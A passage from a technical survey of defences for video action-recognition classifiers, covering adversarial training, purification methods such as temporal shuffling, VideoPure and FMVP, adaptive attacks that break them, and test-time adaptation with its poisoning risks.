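| Experts, penalty but no separate stages | 51.65 | 30.22 | 22.64 | 9.78 | 1.831 |
| Experts, J-TLAT | 54.29 | 36.37 | 34.29 | 33.96 | 1.831 |

Splitting a model into experts does not make it more robust. With ordinary adversarial training, the mixture was about 5 points less accurate than the dense network on both clean and PGD-attacked video. J-TLAT recovered almost all of the clean accuracy, leaving a gap of only two videos if the test set again had 910. It also beat the dense network by 11 points under AutoAttack, and the model needed 62% less computation to run.

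Training the router and experts in separate stages accounts for much of the gain. With the penalty but without the separate stages, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.64%, little better than with ordinary adversarial training. The comparison with the dense network is less clear, because that network was trained without the penalty. A dense network trained with it might match J-TLAT's robustness, though it would need more computation to run.

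Among the attacks in the table, J-TLAT has its largest lead over ordinary adversarial training of the same mixture under the joint attack, at 28 points. That attack is closely related to the ones J-TLAT trained on, so the 13-point lead under AutoAttack is a fairer estimate of how well the defence generalises. The AutoAttack results also need some caution, because the mixture given ordinary adversarial training was more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD. The safest figure for any of these models is its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tried, which for J-TLAT at 8/255 is 33.96%.

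The 62% saving applies only when the model is in use. Training is probably slower than ordinary adversarial training because every epoch runs three adversarial stages. VFAT-WS, by contrast, was designed to reduce training time.

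## Cleaning or reordering the video before classification

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights, which an operator cannot always do. A supplier may provide only the finished model, and retraining can greatly reduce clean accuracy (by 31 points for Kinfu and Vidal's curriculum network on UCF101). The operator can instead process each video first and pass the result to the unchanged classifier. The same processing step can serve several classifiers, and the operator can switch it off if it causes problems.

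Such defences usually lower accuracy on clean videos by only a few points. Many work well against an attacker who does not know about them, but few work against one who does. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a network that received each clip with its frames shuffled. The network classified 84% of the attacked videos correctly when the attack ignored the shuffling, but only 13% when the attack took it into account. Newer defences that rebuild the video with a generative model do better, although some of their highest scores come from attacks that evidently did not work as intended.

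### Reordering the frames

Action classifiers often need little motion to recognise an action. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, and replaced each with copies of one of its frames. The networks still classified 62% to 69% of these motionless clips correctly. Putting the original frames in random order reduced accuracy less.

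Adversarial perturbations are more sensitive to order. Hwang and colleagues attacked the networks at a budget of 4/255 with iterative FGSM, which works like PGD but starts from the unaltered clip. I3D's accuracy fell to 0.3%. When they repeated a single attacked frame through a whole clip, accuracy rose to 61.1%, not far below the 69.1% for unperturbed single frames. The attack computes a different pattern for each frame, and each pattern seems to work mainly in its original position.

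Their defence, temporal shuffling, has two settings, h₁ and h₂. The software goes through the clip in blocks of h₂ frames and replaces each block with h₂ consecutive frames that start up to h₁ positions earlier or later. With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, the replacement for the block at frame 10 may start at any frame from 6 to 14 except 10. If the software draws 14, frames 14 to 16 replace frames 10 to 12. Some frames therefore appear twice and others not at all. The software repeats the procedure ten times and combines the predictions.

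The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the four networks. The attacker knew of the defence only in the last column. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is an attack designed for defences that use randomness.

| Network and defence | Clean | Iterative FGSM | Flickering | One-frame attack | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, none | 100 | 0.3 | 29.3 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| I3D, randomised smoothing | 77.9 | 44.4 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 55.1 |
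| I3D, shuffling | 97.7 | 94.1 | 82.8 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| X3D, none | 100 | 1.8 | 36.7 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| X3D, randomised smoothing | 80.9 | 63.0 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 58.1 |
| X3D, shuffling | 90.8 | 37.6 | 73.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 |

Shuffling protected X3D less, because a perturbation that fools X3D in one frame tends to work in nearby frames too. Shuffling's good results against flickering are consistent with Pony and colleagues' own control experiment, in which a shuffled flicker pattern lost more than half its effect.

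Two features of the experiment favour shuffling. Hwang and colleagues chose h₁ and h₂ for each network on the same videos and the same FGSM attack, and they tested only on Kinetics, where labels depend little on the order of events. On Something-Something v2, Schiappa and colleagues found that scrambled or frozen frames halved SlowFast's accuracy, so shuffling would probably lower accuracy far too much there.

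### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the clip many times and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Unlike the other defences here, it comes with a proof. The software counts the votes and computes p, a lower confidence limit for the probability of the winning label. If p is above one half, then with high confidence no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

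can change the label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains the proof that this kind of guarantee is tight, and *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the voting procedure.

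The guarantee covers only very small perturbations on video. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 0.58. A 16-frame clip of 112 × 112 pixels has about 600,000 values, and a perturbation that moves each of them by 8/255 has a length of about 24. A radius of 0.58 would allow every value to change by only about a fifth of a grey level.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the clip harder to classify. In Hwang and colleagues' test, smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 19 to 24 points. Researchers usually compensate by training the network on very noisy data, but Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Smooth-Reduce* that this also lowers accuracy. Their variant of smoothing avoids retraining by combining predictions for patches of the input, and they extended it to certify video classifiers.

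### How an attacker gets past the processing step

In the shuffling table, I3D with shuffling scored 97.6% under EOT, whose attacker knew of the defence, but 94.1% under iterative FGSM, whose attacker did not. This is suspicious because an attacker who knows of a defence can always ignore it and run the simpler attack, so the extra knowledge cannot make a system more robust. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover. I think it more likely that their version of EOT was weak, since it also did worse than FGSM against the undefended network.

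Later tests support this. Jiang and colleagues' networks had 2% to 13% accuracy with shuffling when the attacks were designed to counter it. Plinskiy and colleagues measured 5.3% accuracy with shuffling and 5.2% without it under iterative FGSM.

To attack a defence P and a classifier f together, PGD needs the gradient of f(P(x)). A defence can make this gradient useless without making the classifier any harder to fool. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three ways this happens: the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, it uses randomness, or it chains together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that seven of nine defences from one machine-learning conference relied on gradients made useless in these ways.

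Rounding is a simple example of a step with no usable gradient. If software rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten, both 102 and 103 become 100. A small change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. The attacker can get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, which runs the real defence forwards to get z = P(x) but leaves it out when computing the gradient:

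∇ₓ L(f(P(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y)

This works as long as P(x) stays close to x, as it should if a defence removes only a faint perturbation.

For a defence that involves chance, EOT averages the gradient over K random draws P₁, …, P_K:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(P(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(Pₖ(x)), y)

If four draws give gradients of +3, −1, +2 and 0 for one pixel, the average is +1, so the attack raises the pixel. An attack that used only the second draw would have lowered it. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Jiang and colleagues used 20, which cuts the error by a factor of about 4.5 compared with a single draw. Attacking shuffling does not require BPDA, because shuffling only copies frames, and the gradient for each copy can pass back to its original frame.

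Long chains of computation mainly increase the time and memory an attack needs. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes an attack that saves memory by computing the gradient in segments, and adds a loss term to make the intermediate results deviate from their normal values. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure, a well-known defence for photographs, using full gradients and many EOT draws. One version of DiffPure had 90.5% clean accuracy but only 45.8% robust accuracy.

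### VideoPure: adding noise and removing it

DiffPure and VideoPure both rely on a diffusion model, a generator that produces pictures or video by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to the attacked clip to drown out the perturbation, and the model then removes both. VideoPure needs no training of its own because it uses ModelScope, an existing video generator. It works in five stages:

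1. An encoder compresses the clip. For 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, 4.8 million values shrink to about 100,000.
2. The software adds noise in six steps. DiffPure draws its noise at random, but VideoPure takes the noise that the model predicts for the first frame and copies it to every other frame.
3. The model removes the noise, again in six steps. Each step gives an estimate of the clean clip, and the end result is a seventh.
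4. The software adjusts each estimate in two ways. It pushes the estimate away from the attacked clip, and it makes neighbouring frames more consistent, using optical flow (the estimated movement of each pixel) to predict each frame from the next.
5. The classifier labels all seven versions, and the most frequent label wins.

The estimate in stage 3 is

ẑ₀ = ( z_t − √(1 − ā_t) · n ) / √ā_t

where z_t is the noisy clip at step t, n is the model's prediction of the noise in it, and ā_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.

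In the standard method, each frame keeps its own predicted noise, and the model reconstructs the frames so accurately that it restores the perturbation too. Copying the noise instead raised accuracy under PGD from 36.6% to 94.1%.

The table gives Jiang and colleagues' results for a 3D convolutional network at a budget of 4/255, on 101 UCF101 videos that their networks had classified correctly. The attacker did not know of the defence in the first PGD column but did in the next three.

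| Defence | Clean | PGD | PGD with BPDA | EOT with BPDA | PGD with DiffAttack | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Temporal shuffling | 95 | 84.1 | 12.9 | 5.9 | – | – |
| DiffPure | 94 | 88.2 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 65.4 | 37.8 |
| VideoPure | 96 | 94.1 | 100 | 97.0 | 89.1 | 8.5 |

VideoPure's 100% cannot be its worst-case accuracy, because the same system was right on only 96% of unaltered videos. The figure stayed at 100% when Jiang and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255, although ordinary PGD, run without knowledge of the defence, cut accuracy to 73.3% at that budget. A black-box attack of the same size left an average of 50.8% across two networks and two datasets. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats exactly this pattern, in which black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail, as a strong sign of hidden gradients. (The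 absence of such signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the five usual ones do not catch every case.)

Stage 4 is probably the cause, because BPDA assumes that the defence returns something close to its input, and stage 4 deliberately moves the clip away from the input. Without stage 4 and the vote, accuracy under PGD with BPDA was 39.6%. Adding stage 4 raised it to 99.0% but lowered accuracy under ordinary PGD from 94.1% to 85.1%. Stage 4 therefore made the clips harder to classify and the gradient harder to estimate. Jiang and colleagues say the second effect was one of its aims. Better gradients also reduced the protection, as VideoPure's accuracy on SlowFast was 90.1% under PGD with BPDA but 63.4% under PGD with DiffAttack.

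For the network in the table, VideoPure's lowest accuracy at a budget of 4/255 was 55.4%, under an attack that combines gradients from rearranged versions of the clip and ignores the defence. The test used 101 videos, so the margin of error is about ten points. VideoPure clearly helps, since the undefended network scored 11.8% under the same attack. DiffPure's lowest accuracy was 39.6%. A better adaptive attack could lower VideoPure's 55.4%, but thorough tests are slow, because a single component of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours on one video.

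VideoPure also needs frames that are close together in time, or the optical flow in stage 4 is of little use. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) used it to clean the input to language models that receive only a few widely spaced frames of a video. It did no better than defences designed for single images, which they attribute to the gaps between frames.

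### FMVP: masking the clip and filling the gaps

FMVP, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, proposed a year after VideoPure, destroys much of the clip before rebuilding it. A random mask keeps some of the pixel values and replaces the rest with Gaussian noise. If m is 1 where the mask keeps a value and 0 elsewhere, the starting point is

x₀ = m · x_adv + (1 − m) · noise

where x_adv is the attacked clip. The mask breaks up the perturbation, which depends on many pixels acting together, while the surviving pixels still show roughly what is in the picture.

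A network then moves x₀ towards the clean clip x₁ by flow matching. In training, the two clips are the ends of a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from any point on it. If a pixel's clean value is 0.6 and the mask has replaced it with −0.2, the velocity is 0.8. In use, the software takes ten or more equal steps. With ten steps, a perfect network would move this pixel by 0.08 each time and arrive at 0.6.

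The loss also includes a term that compares the predicted and true velocities by spatial frequency. It weights each frequency by exp(−5d) + 0.1, where d is the frequency's distance from the coarsest pattern. The weight falls from 1.1 at d = 0 to 0.18 at d = 0.5, so training pushes the network much less to reproduce fine detail, where PGD puts much of its noise.

Tang and colleagues trained one version on PGD perturbations, one on perturbations from CW (an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label), and one on clean clips with Gaussian noise in the gaps. The table gives some of their results for C3D on UCF101. Only the attacker in the last column knew about the defence. DiffHammer approximates the gradient of the defence and averages over its randomness.

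| Defence | Clean | PGD, ε = 8/255 | CW | DiffHammer, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal shuffling | 92 | 74 | 79 | 6 |
| DiffPure | 84 | 70 | 81 | 8 |
| FMVP, trained on PGD | 95 | 84 | 79 | 20 |
| FMVP, trained without attacks | 96 | 78 | 83 | 31 |

These percentages cannot be compared directly with ordinary test accuracy. Tang and colleagues selected 500 clips from each dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly, so its clean accuracy without a defence is 100%. If a classifier is right on 80% of ordinary test videos and keeps 96% of its correct labels after purification, its clean accuracy drops to about 77%, or higher if purification corrects some of its mistakes. Their "robust accuracy" is the share of successfully attacked clips that regain the correct label, so it excludes every clip on which the attack failed.

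When the attacker knew about the defence, the score of the FMVP version trained without attacks fell from 78% to 31%. This was still the best result in the comparison, which did not include VideoPure. The same version also did best against DiffHammer on HMDB51, with 33%. FMVP is fast for a generative method. It takes 1.44 seconds per video with ten steps and 2.88 with twenty, while DiffPure takes 35.91 on the same hardware.

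The ablation overstates the complete method's performance. It lists FMVP's accuracy, averaged over both datasets, as 87.5% under PGD, 89.5% under CW and 32.0% under DiffHammer, but in the main results these figures come from three different versions. The version that scored 32.0% under DiffHammer scored 83.5% under PGD and 85.5% under CW. Masking does seem to help, since adding it to plain flow matching raised accuracy under PGD from 79% to 84%, though it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

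### SecVid and OUDefend

SecVid removes perturbations by compressing the video instead of generating a new one. The method, which Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, builds on compressive sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its coefficients are zero in some representation. A small convolutional network turns each frame into such a sparse representation. To remove small variations, SecVid then replaces each data point with the nearest of 1,024 typical values, found by clustering the training data. A second network rebuilds the frame. Both networks train on the classifier's original training videos, without any attacks.

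Song and colleagues measured clean accuracy on ordinary test videos, so these figures are easier to interpret than FMVP's. On UCF101, C3D fell from 78.3% to 73.7% and I3D from 87.6% to 85.2%. Processing and classifying a UCF101 video with C3D took 13.7 milliseconds, compared with 6.2 for C3D alone and 458 with DiffPure. (DiffPure took over 35 seconds in the other two studies, which ran it differently, so times from different studies are not comparable.)

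The attacks produced 3,911 videos that the classifiers had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. With SecVid, C3D correctly labelled 79% to 100% of the attacked UCF101 videos, depending on the attack, compared with 58% to 71% with DiffPure.

All five attacks in that test were black-box, and the attacker did not know of SecVid. Song and colleagues also ran a test they describe as adaptive, in which a square of random noise covered 5% of each frame. C3D with SecVid scored 82.7% on UCF101 in this test, but the attack did not use SecVid's gradients. Song and colleagues expect SecVid to resist white-box attacks too, but BPDA seems well suited to breaking it, because the only step without a usable gradient replaces each value with a similar one and the rest is an ordinary network. Without a test against BPDA, SecVid's results are weak evidence of how well it would hold up against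 an attacker who knows of it.

*Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (Lo, Valanarasu and Patel, 2020) describes OUDefend, an earlier restoration network that sits inside the classifier and repairs its internal features. One branch enlarges the features to keep local detail, a second shrinks them to capture the wider context, and the whole network undergoes adversarial training. Because OUDefend is part of the classifier, the attack passes through it, which makes the test fairer. On UCF101, it raised accuracy under PGD at 4/255 only slightly, from 33.94% with adversarial training alone to 34.18%.

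### Detecting an attack instead of removing it

A detector only has to decide whether someone has tampered with a video. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow to predict each frame from earlier ones, runs the classifier on the real and predicted frames, and flags the video if the outputs differ too much. Xiao and colleagues report that detection hardly suffered when the attacker knew of the detector and used EOT, and that it takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. In *PAT*, Thakur and Li subtract each frame from the average of its two neighbours, which removes most of the static background and exposes the perturbation. They train a small network to recognise Gaussian noise in these differences, so it needs no examples of real attacks. On UCF101, it detected 92.9% of videos with a few perturbed frames and 88.3% of videos with perturbations throughout, but they report no test against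 an attacker who knew of it. Newer attacks can evade detection, and Song and colleagues found that AdvIT caught only 9% to 31% of their attacked videos. Detecting an attack also doesn't give the operator the correct label, so someone must reject the video, check it by hand or pass it to another defence. False alarms add to that work. AdvIT wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean UCF101 videos, so if one video in a thousand were attacked, there would be about 32 false alarms for every attacked video.

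### Contrast and brightness leave no noise to remove

The studies of shuffling, VideoPure, FMVP and SecVid report no tests on ordinary changes in contrast or brightness. The closest tests are two attacks that alter colour. Shuffling worked well against the flickering attack, but only because that attack's colour shifts vary over time. If every frame loses the same amount of contrast, reordering the frames does not restore it. StyleFool, which was tested against SecVid, alters a video's colours and textures before adding a perturbation. C3D with SecVid classified about 80% of these UCF101 videos correctly, but Song and colleagues did not separate the effect of the colours from that of the perturbation.

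The purifiers' design gives little reason to expect them to correct low contrast. FMVP fills the gaps in a clip to match the remaining pixels, which are also faded in a low-contrast clip. Its frequency term trains the network to preserve coarse structure, including the overall contrast. PAT's detector would miss a constant brightness shift, since the shift cancels when the software subtracts the frame from the average of its neighbours.

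Purification could even reduce accuracy on low-contrast video. At a contrast factor of 0.2, an edge of 50 grey levels shrinks to 10, about the size of the perturbations that a purifier learns to remove, so the purifier might remove the edge too. Yin and colleagues' experiments on photographs support this concern, because a filter that removed fine detail made their network less accurate on fog and low contrast. Running a purifier on the contrast and brightness videos of Mini Kinetics-C would be an easy way to settle the question.

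A mild, uniform loss of contrast can also be corrected much more simply. If the software can estimate the factor c, it can reverse the change with x = m + (x′ − m)/c. At c = 0.4, about 100 of the original 256 grey levels remain, which is probably enough for a classifier. At c = 0.05, only about 13 remain, and rescaling cannot restore the detail lost between them.

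## Adapting a trained model to degraded video

Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier on unlabelled test videos as they arrive, instead of repairing the videos, so the operator does not have to predict the type of damage. ViTTA, a method from 2022, raised one network's accuracy on very low-contrast UCF101 videos from 62.7% to 86.8%, and its accuracy under heavy Gaussian noise from 17.9% to 71.4%. The gains shrink when the type of damage changes from one video to the next, and ViTTA helped little with footage filmed in the dark. Adaptation also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can submit videos can influence the model.

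### How ViTTA updates a network

Each layer of a network turns a clip into features, which are numbers that respond to particular patterns. Every feature has a typical mean and variance on clean video. Noise or low contrast shifts both, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Lin, Mirza and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called ViTTA in *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition*. It changes the network's weights to bring these statistics back towards their values on clean video. It needs stored means and variances from the training videos, but no labels and no change to the original training.

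For each new video, the software does the following:

1. It samples two clips from the video, each with evenly spaced frames and a random crop.
2. It runs both clips through the network and computes the mean and variance of each feature in the last two of the network's four blocks.
3. It blends these into running averages. For the mean, μᵢ = 0.1 · μ(xᵢ) + 0.9 · μᵢ₋₁, where xᵢ is the current video.
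4. It computes the loss below and takes one gradient step, which can change every weight in the network.
5. It classifies the video with the updated network, then moves on to the next video without resetting the weights.

The loss is

L = Σ_l ( |μᵢ − μ̂| + |σᵢ² − σ̂²| ) + 0.1 · Σ_m |p_m − p̄|

The first sum runs over the chosen layers and measures how far the running mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² are from the stored training values μ̂ and σ̂². The second sum runs over the two clips and measures how far each clip's class probabilities p_m are from their average p̄. Suppose a feature's mean was 2.0 in training, its running mean is 1.5, and its mean on the new video is 1.0. The running mean becomes 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.45, which is 0.55 below the training value, so the feature's mean adds 0.55 to the loss.

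Most of the accuracy gain comes from matching the statistics. Averaged over 12 corruptions of UCF101, accuracy was 51.4% without adaptation and 75.6% with matching on a single clip. A second clip raised it to 77.5%, and the consistency term raised it to 78.2%. An operator who no longer has the training videos can use statistics from similar footage. Statistics from Kinetics gave 74.5% on UCF101, while those from Something-Something v2, which looks very different, gave 65.6%.

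### Results under contrast and noise

Lin and colleagues tested each corruption at severity 5, the harshest level. The table gives accuracy in per cent on UCF101 for TANet, a frame-based convolutional network that scores 96.7% on clean video. The four rival methods were developed for photographs. NORM recomputes the statistics in the normalisation layers, and TENT adjusts those layers to make the predictions more confident. SHOT also makes predictions more confident, while encouraging the network to use all the classes, and T3A rebuilds only the final classifier.

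| Method | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Salt noise | Pepper noise | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62.7 | 17.9 | 72.5 | 17.2 | 7.9 | 23.7 | 51.4 |
| T3A | 67.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 26.6 | 54.2 |
| SHOT | 73.3 | 46.1 | 85.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 43.3 | 65.5 |
| NORM | 75.3 | 45.2 | 86.3 | 46.3 | 27.9 | 42.4 | 65.8 |
| TENT | 82.5 | 58.3 | 89.6 | 59.1 | 35.8 | 53.3 | 72.9 |
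| ViTTA | 86.8 | 71.4 | 91.4 | 71.9 | 45.8 | 64.6 | 78.3 |

ViTTA improved accuracy on both noise and low contrast, whereas Yi and colleagues' noise training improved accuracy on one but reduced it on the other. However, ViTTA did not have to handle both corruptions at once, because the results in each row come from separate runs in which the network adapted to a single corruption.

All the methods in the table received videos in batches of eight. When videos arrived one at a time, TENT scored 51.6% on average, no better than the unadapted network, while ViTTA scored 78.2%. TENT takes its statistics from the current batch, and a single video gives a poor estimate of them. ViTTA's running averages also include earlier videos.

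ViTTA helped less on larger datasets. It raised TANet's accuracy by an average of 27 points on UCF101, but only about 14 on Something-Something v2 and 12 on Kinetics-400. On Kinetics-400, TANet's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 46.8% under contrast changes and from 28.5% to 48.0% under Gaussian noise, still far below its 71.6% on clean video.

Choosing a better network can help as much as adapting a weaker one. Video Swin, a transformer, averaged 78.5% on the corrupted UCF101 videos without adaptation, about the same as TANet with ViTTA. Adaptation raised Video Swin's average to 84.7%, with gains of 5 points on contrast and 9 on Gaussian noise.

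### Using the soundtrack

Fog or sensor noise can ruin the picture and leave the sound intact. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Audio Cues for Enhanced Test-Time Video Model Adaptation*, use the soundtrack to guess a label for each video, then adapt the network towards that guess:

1. An existing audio classifier lists the five most likely sounds and their probabilities.
2. GPT-4, a language model, receives this list with the names of the video classes and picks the best match. For a list that included "wood", "rub" and "sawing", it picked "sanding". It may also decline to answer.
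3. The software adds a classification loss for the guessed label, with a weight of 0.1, to ViTTA's loss and updates the network.
4. It repeats the update while either of ViTTA's two loss terms is falling or the two clips receive different labels, up to a limit of two to eight rounds depending on the dataset.
5. The updated network classifies the video from the frames alone.

Zeng and colleagues built two of their four test sets, AVMIT-C and AVE-C, from videos in which sound and picture are closely related. The other two are corrupted versions of UCF101 and Kinetics-Sounds, which covers 34 actions that people might recognise by sound. Each cell below gives TANet's accuracy at severity 5 without adaptation, with ViTTA and with the audio method.

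| Dataset | Test videos | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVMIT-C | 960 | 17.2 / 37.1 / 63.7 | 41.5 / 52.7 / 72.4 | 51.1 / 59.8 / 74.8 |
| AVE-C | 402 | 20.4 / 36.1 / 47.5 | 35.8 / 51.0 / 62.4 | 44.1 / 54.4 / 62.8 |
| Kinetics-Sounds-C | about 1,900 | 34.6 / 60.7 / 63.7 | 46.5 / 69.2 / 71.2 | 57.4 / 68.3 / 70.3 |

The paper advertises a 27% improvement over ViTTA on AVMIT-C. This matches the gains on low contrast and salt noise, but the average gain was 15 points, and only 6 with the TSM network. On UCF101, where barely half the videos have sound and the guessed labels were right 9.67% of the time, the average rose from 77.9% to 78.9%. (The UCF101 contrast column appears to contain results for zoom blur, so only the average is safe to use.)

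Some of the gain may come from passing on the audio label, since the network trains on a guess about each video just before classifying it. When a random 20% of AVMIT-C videos had guessed labels, accuracy was 60.1%, barely above ViTTA's 59.8%. A fifth of the labels thus produced only about a fortieth of the full gain, and they should have produced more if they had taught the network much about later videos. Waiting for 16 videos before each update also lowered accuracy, from 71.5% to 60.6% on four types of noise. That is still 6 points above ViTTA, so the network does seem to learn something that helps it classify other videos. The accuracy of the audio label alone would show how much the network contributes, but Zeng and colleagues report it only for UCF101.

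### Adapters trained beforehand

Two recent methods add small trainable modules, called adapters, to a frozen network. Both train the adapters before use, so, unlike ViTTA, they do not update weights on test videos.

Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, add adapters that steady networks designed for single images. Each adapter blends a feature's current value z with its previous smoothed value:

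z̃ₜ = β · zₜ + (1 − β) · z̃ₜ₋₁

A small controller network chooses β from the current and previous frames, so it can smooth away a burst of noise but respond quickly to real movement. Training minimises the error plus λ times the change between successive outputs. Dutson and colleagues prove that with λ below one half, the correct outputs minimise this loss. If λ is larger than the number of frames minus one, repeating the first output for every frame minimises it. The adapters greatly improved picture quality under impulse noise in image enhancement and denoising. In depth estimation, they made the output steadier but slightly less accurate. Dutson and colleagues did not test action recognition, and they trained separate adapters for each corruption. This smoothing would probably not remove a constant loss of contrast, because the loss affects every frame equally.

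*MATA* (Singh and Chhipa, 2026) adds adapters to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, so that it can distinguish actions by brief movements. In the robustness test, the model chose among five types of dive after receiving one clean labelled video of each. Its accuracy was 80.1% on clean videos and averaged 72.8% across Gaussian noise, blur, JPEG compression, brightness changes and dropped frames. It scored 77.9% under brightness changes and 63.7% under noise, and the test did not include contrast. The best competing method averaged 64.8% on corrupted video but was 6.3 points less accurate than MATA on clean video, so MATA's 8-point lead comes more from better recognition in general than from robustness. Random guessing among five classes would score 20%, so these figures are not comparable with ViTTA's.

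### Computation per video

ViTTA needs a backward pass through the network for every video, as training does. On TANet it took 0.159 seconds per video and 6.5 GB of memory, while T3A, which needs no backward pass, took 0.042 seconds and 2.7 GB. Using one clip instead of two cut ViTTA's time to 0.110 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. If the corruption is constant, the operator can also stop adapting early. Lin and colleagues found that adapting to only the first 1,000 videos lowered accuracy by less than 3%.

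The audio method is slower than ViTTA. On other hardware, ViTTA took 0.097 seconds per video, while the audio method took 0.321 seconds with one update and 0.525 with up to eight. The audio method also depends on a language model, and calls to an outside service could add delay.

### When the stream keeps changing

ViTTA's running averages rely on recent videos resembling the current one. Lin and colleagues tested this by randomly giving each video one of the 12 corruptions or none. ViTTA's average gain for TANet fell from 27 points to 11.5 on UCF101, and from 11.5 to 2.8 on Kinetics-400. For Video Swin on Kinetics-400, the gain fell to 0.2 points. But ViTTA never did worse than no adaptation in this test, whereas TENT lowered TANet's accuracy on UCF101 from 55.4% to 31.3%.

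ViTTA's accuracy also depends on the order of the videos. When videos of the same class arrived together, its average accuracy for TANet on UCF101 dropped from 78.2% to 71.4%. A long run of swimming videos, such as a camera fixed above a pool would produce, shifts the feature statistics even if the picture is perfect, and ViTTA cannot distinguish this shift from one caused by degraded video.

### Clean video and real darkness

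Lin and colleagues also switched Gaussian noise on and off about every 500 videos. ViTTA quickly recovered the original network's accuracy in the clean periods, while TENT stayed slightly below it. This result is good evidence against lasting harm from adaptation, but the test covered only one corruption and one dataset.

Later results are less reassuring. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (Sacilotti, dos Santos and Almeida, 2026) tested adaptation on real differences between datasets instead of simulated damage. For a model trained on HMDB51 and tested on UCF101, ViTTA lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0%. With the datasets swapped, it raised accuracy from 73.9% to 78.7%. CLIP, without adaptation or training on either dataset, averaged 85.2% over the two tests, compared with 80.3% for ViTTA.

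Sacilotti and colleagues also tested on ARID, a dataset of actions filmed in the dark. Averaged over models trained on three other datasets, accuracy was 24.2% without adaptation, 26.4% with ViTTA and 31.3% with their own method, TADD. Random guessing among the eight classes would score 12.5%. TADD updates only a small adapter on top of CLIP, and penalises predictions that differ from CLIP's or from those of the adapter as it was before deployment. The ViTTA result comes from the developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned ViTTA well. Still, dark footage combines low contrast with noise and lost detail, so ViTTA's large gains on simulated contrast changes may be a poor guide to how well it works at night.

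### Videos supplied by an attacker

The studies of ViTTA and the audio method did not test adversarial perturbations, so there is no evidence that either protects against PGD. Adaptation also exposes the model to test-time poisoning, in which an attacker submits videos designed to worsen its predictions for other users.

Researchers have demonstrated poisoning on photographs. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that even a small share of poisoned inputs can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, set stricter limits on the attacker, who knew the model's original weights but not its current ones and could not see other users' pictures. Their strongest attack raised TENT's error rate on other users' corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 19.7% to 73.9%, well above the 43.8%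 error rate without adaptation.

Other methods withstood the attacks better. The error rates of CoTTA and ROID, which average the model's weights over time, rose by less than 3 points when the poisoned pictures were spread evenly through the stream. TTAC, which matches feature distributions much as ViTTA does, fell in between, and its error rate rose from 17.4% to as much as 34.0%. *MedBN* (2024) proposes a defence that developers can add to most adaptation methods. But an operator who monitors overall accuracy might miss the attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), which makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen trigger.

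We can only guess whether poisoning works on ViTTA. It averages feature statistics over time but not weights, and weight averaging seems to protect CoTTA and ROID. Each video can also change the whole network. But ViTTA takes only one small step per video, and later clean videos may undo the damage, as they did after Gaussian noise. The audio method may be easier to poison, since an attacker could replace the soundtrack without changing the images. Zeng and colleagues tested missing and irrelevant audio, but not audio chosen to mislead.

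## Testing defences under one protocol: VCR-Bench

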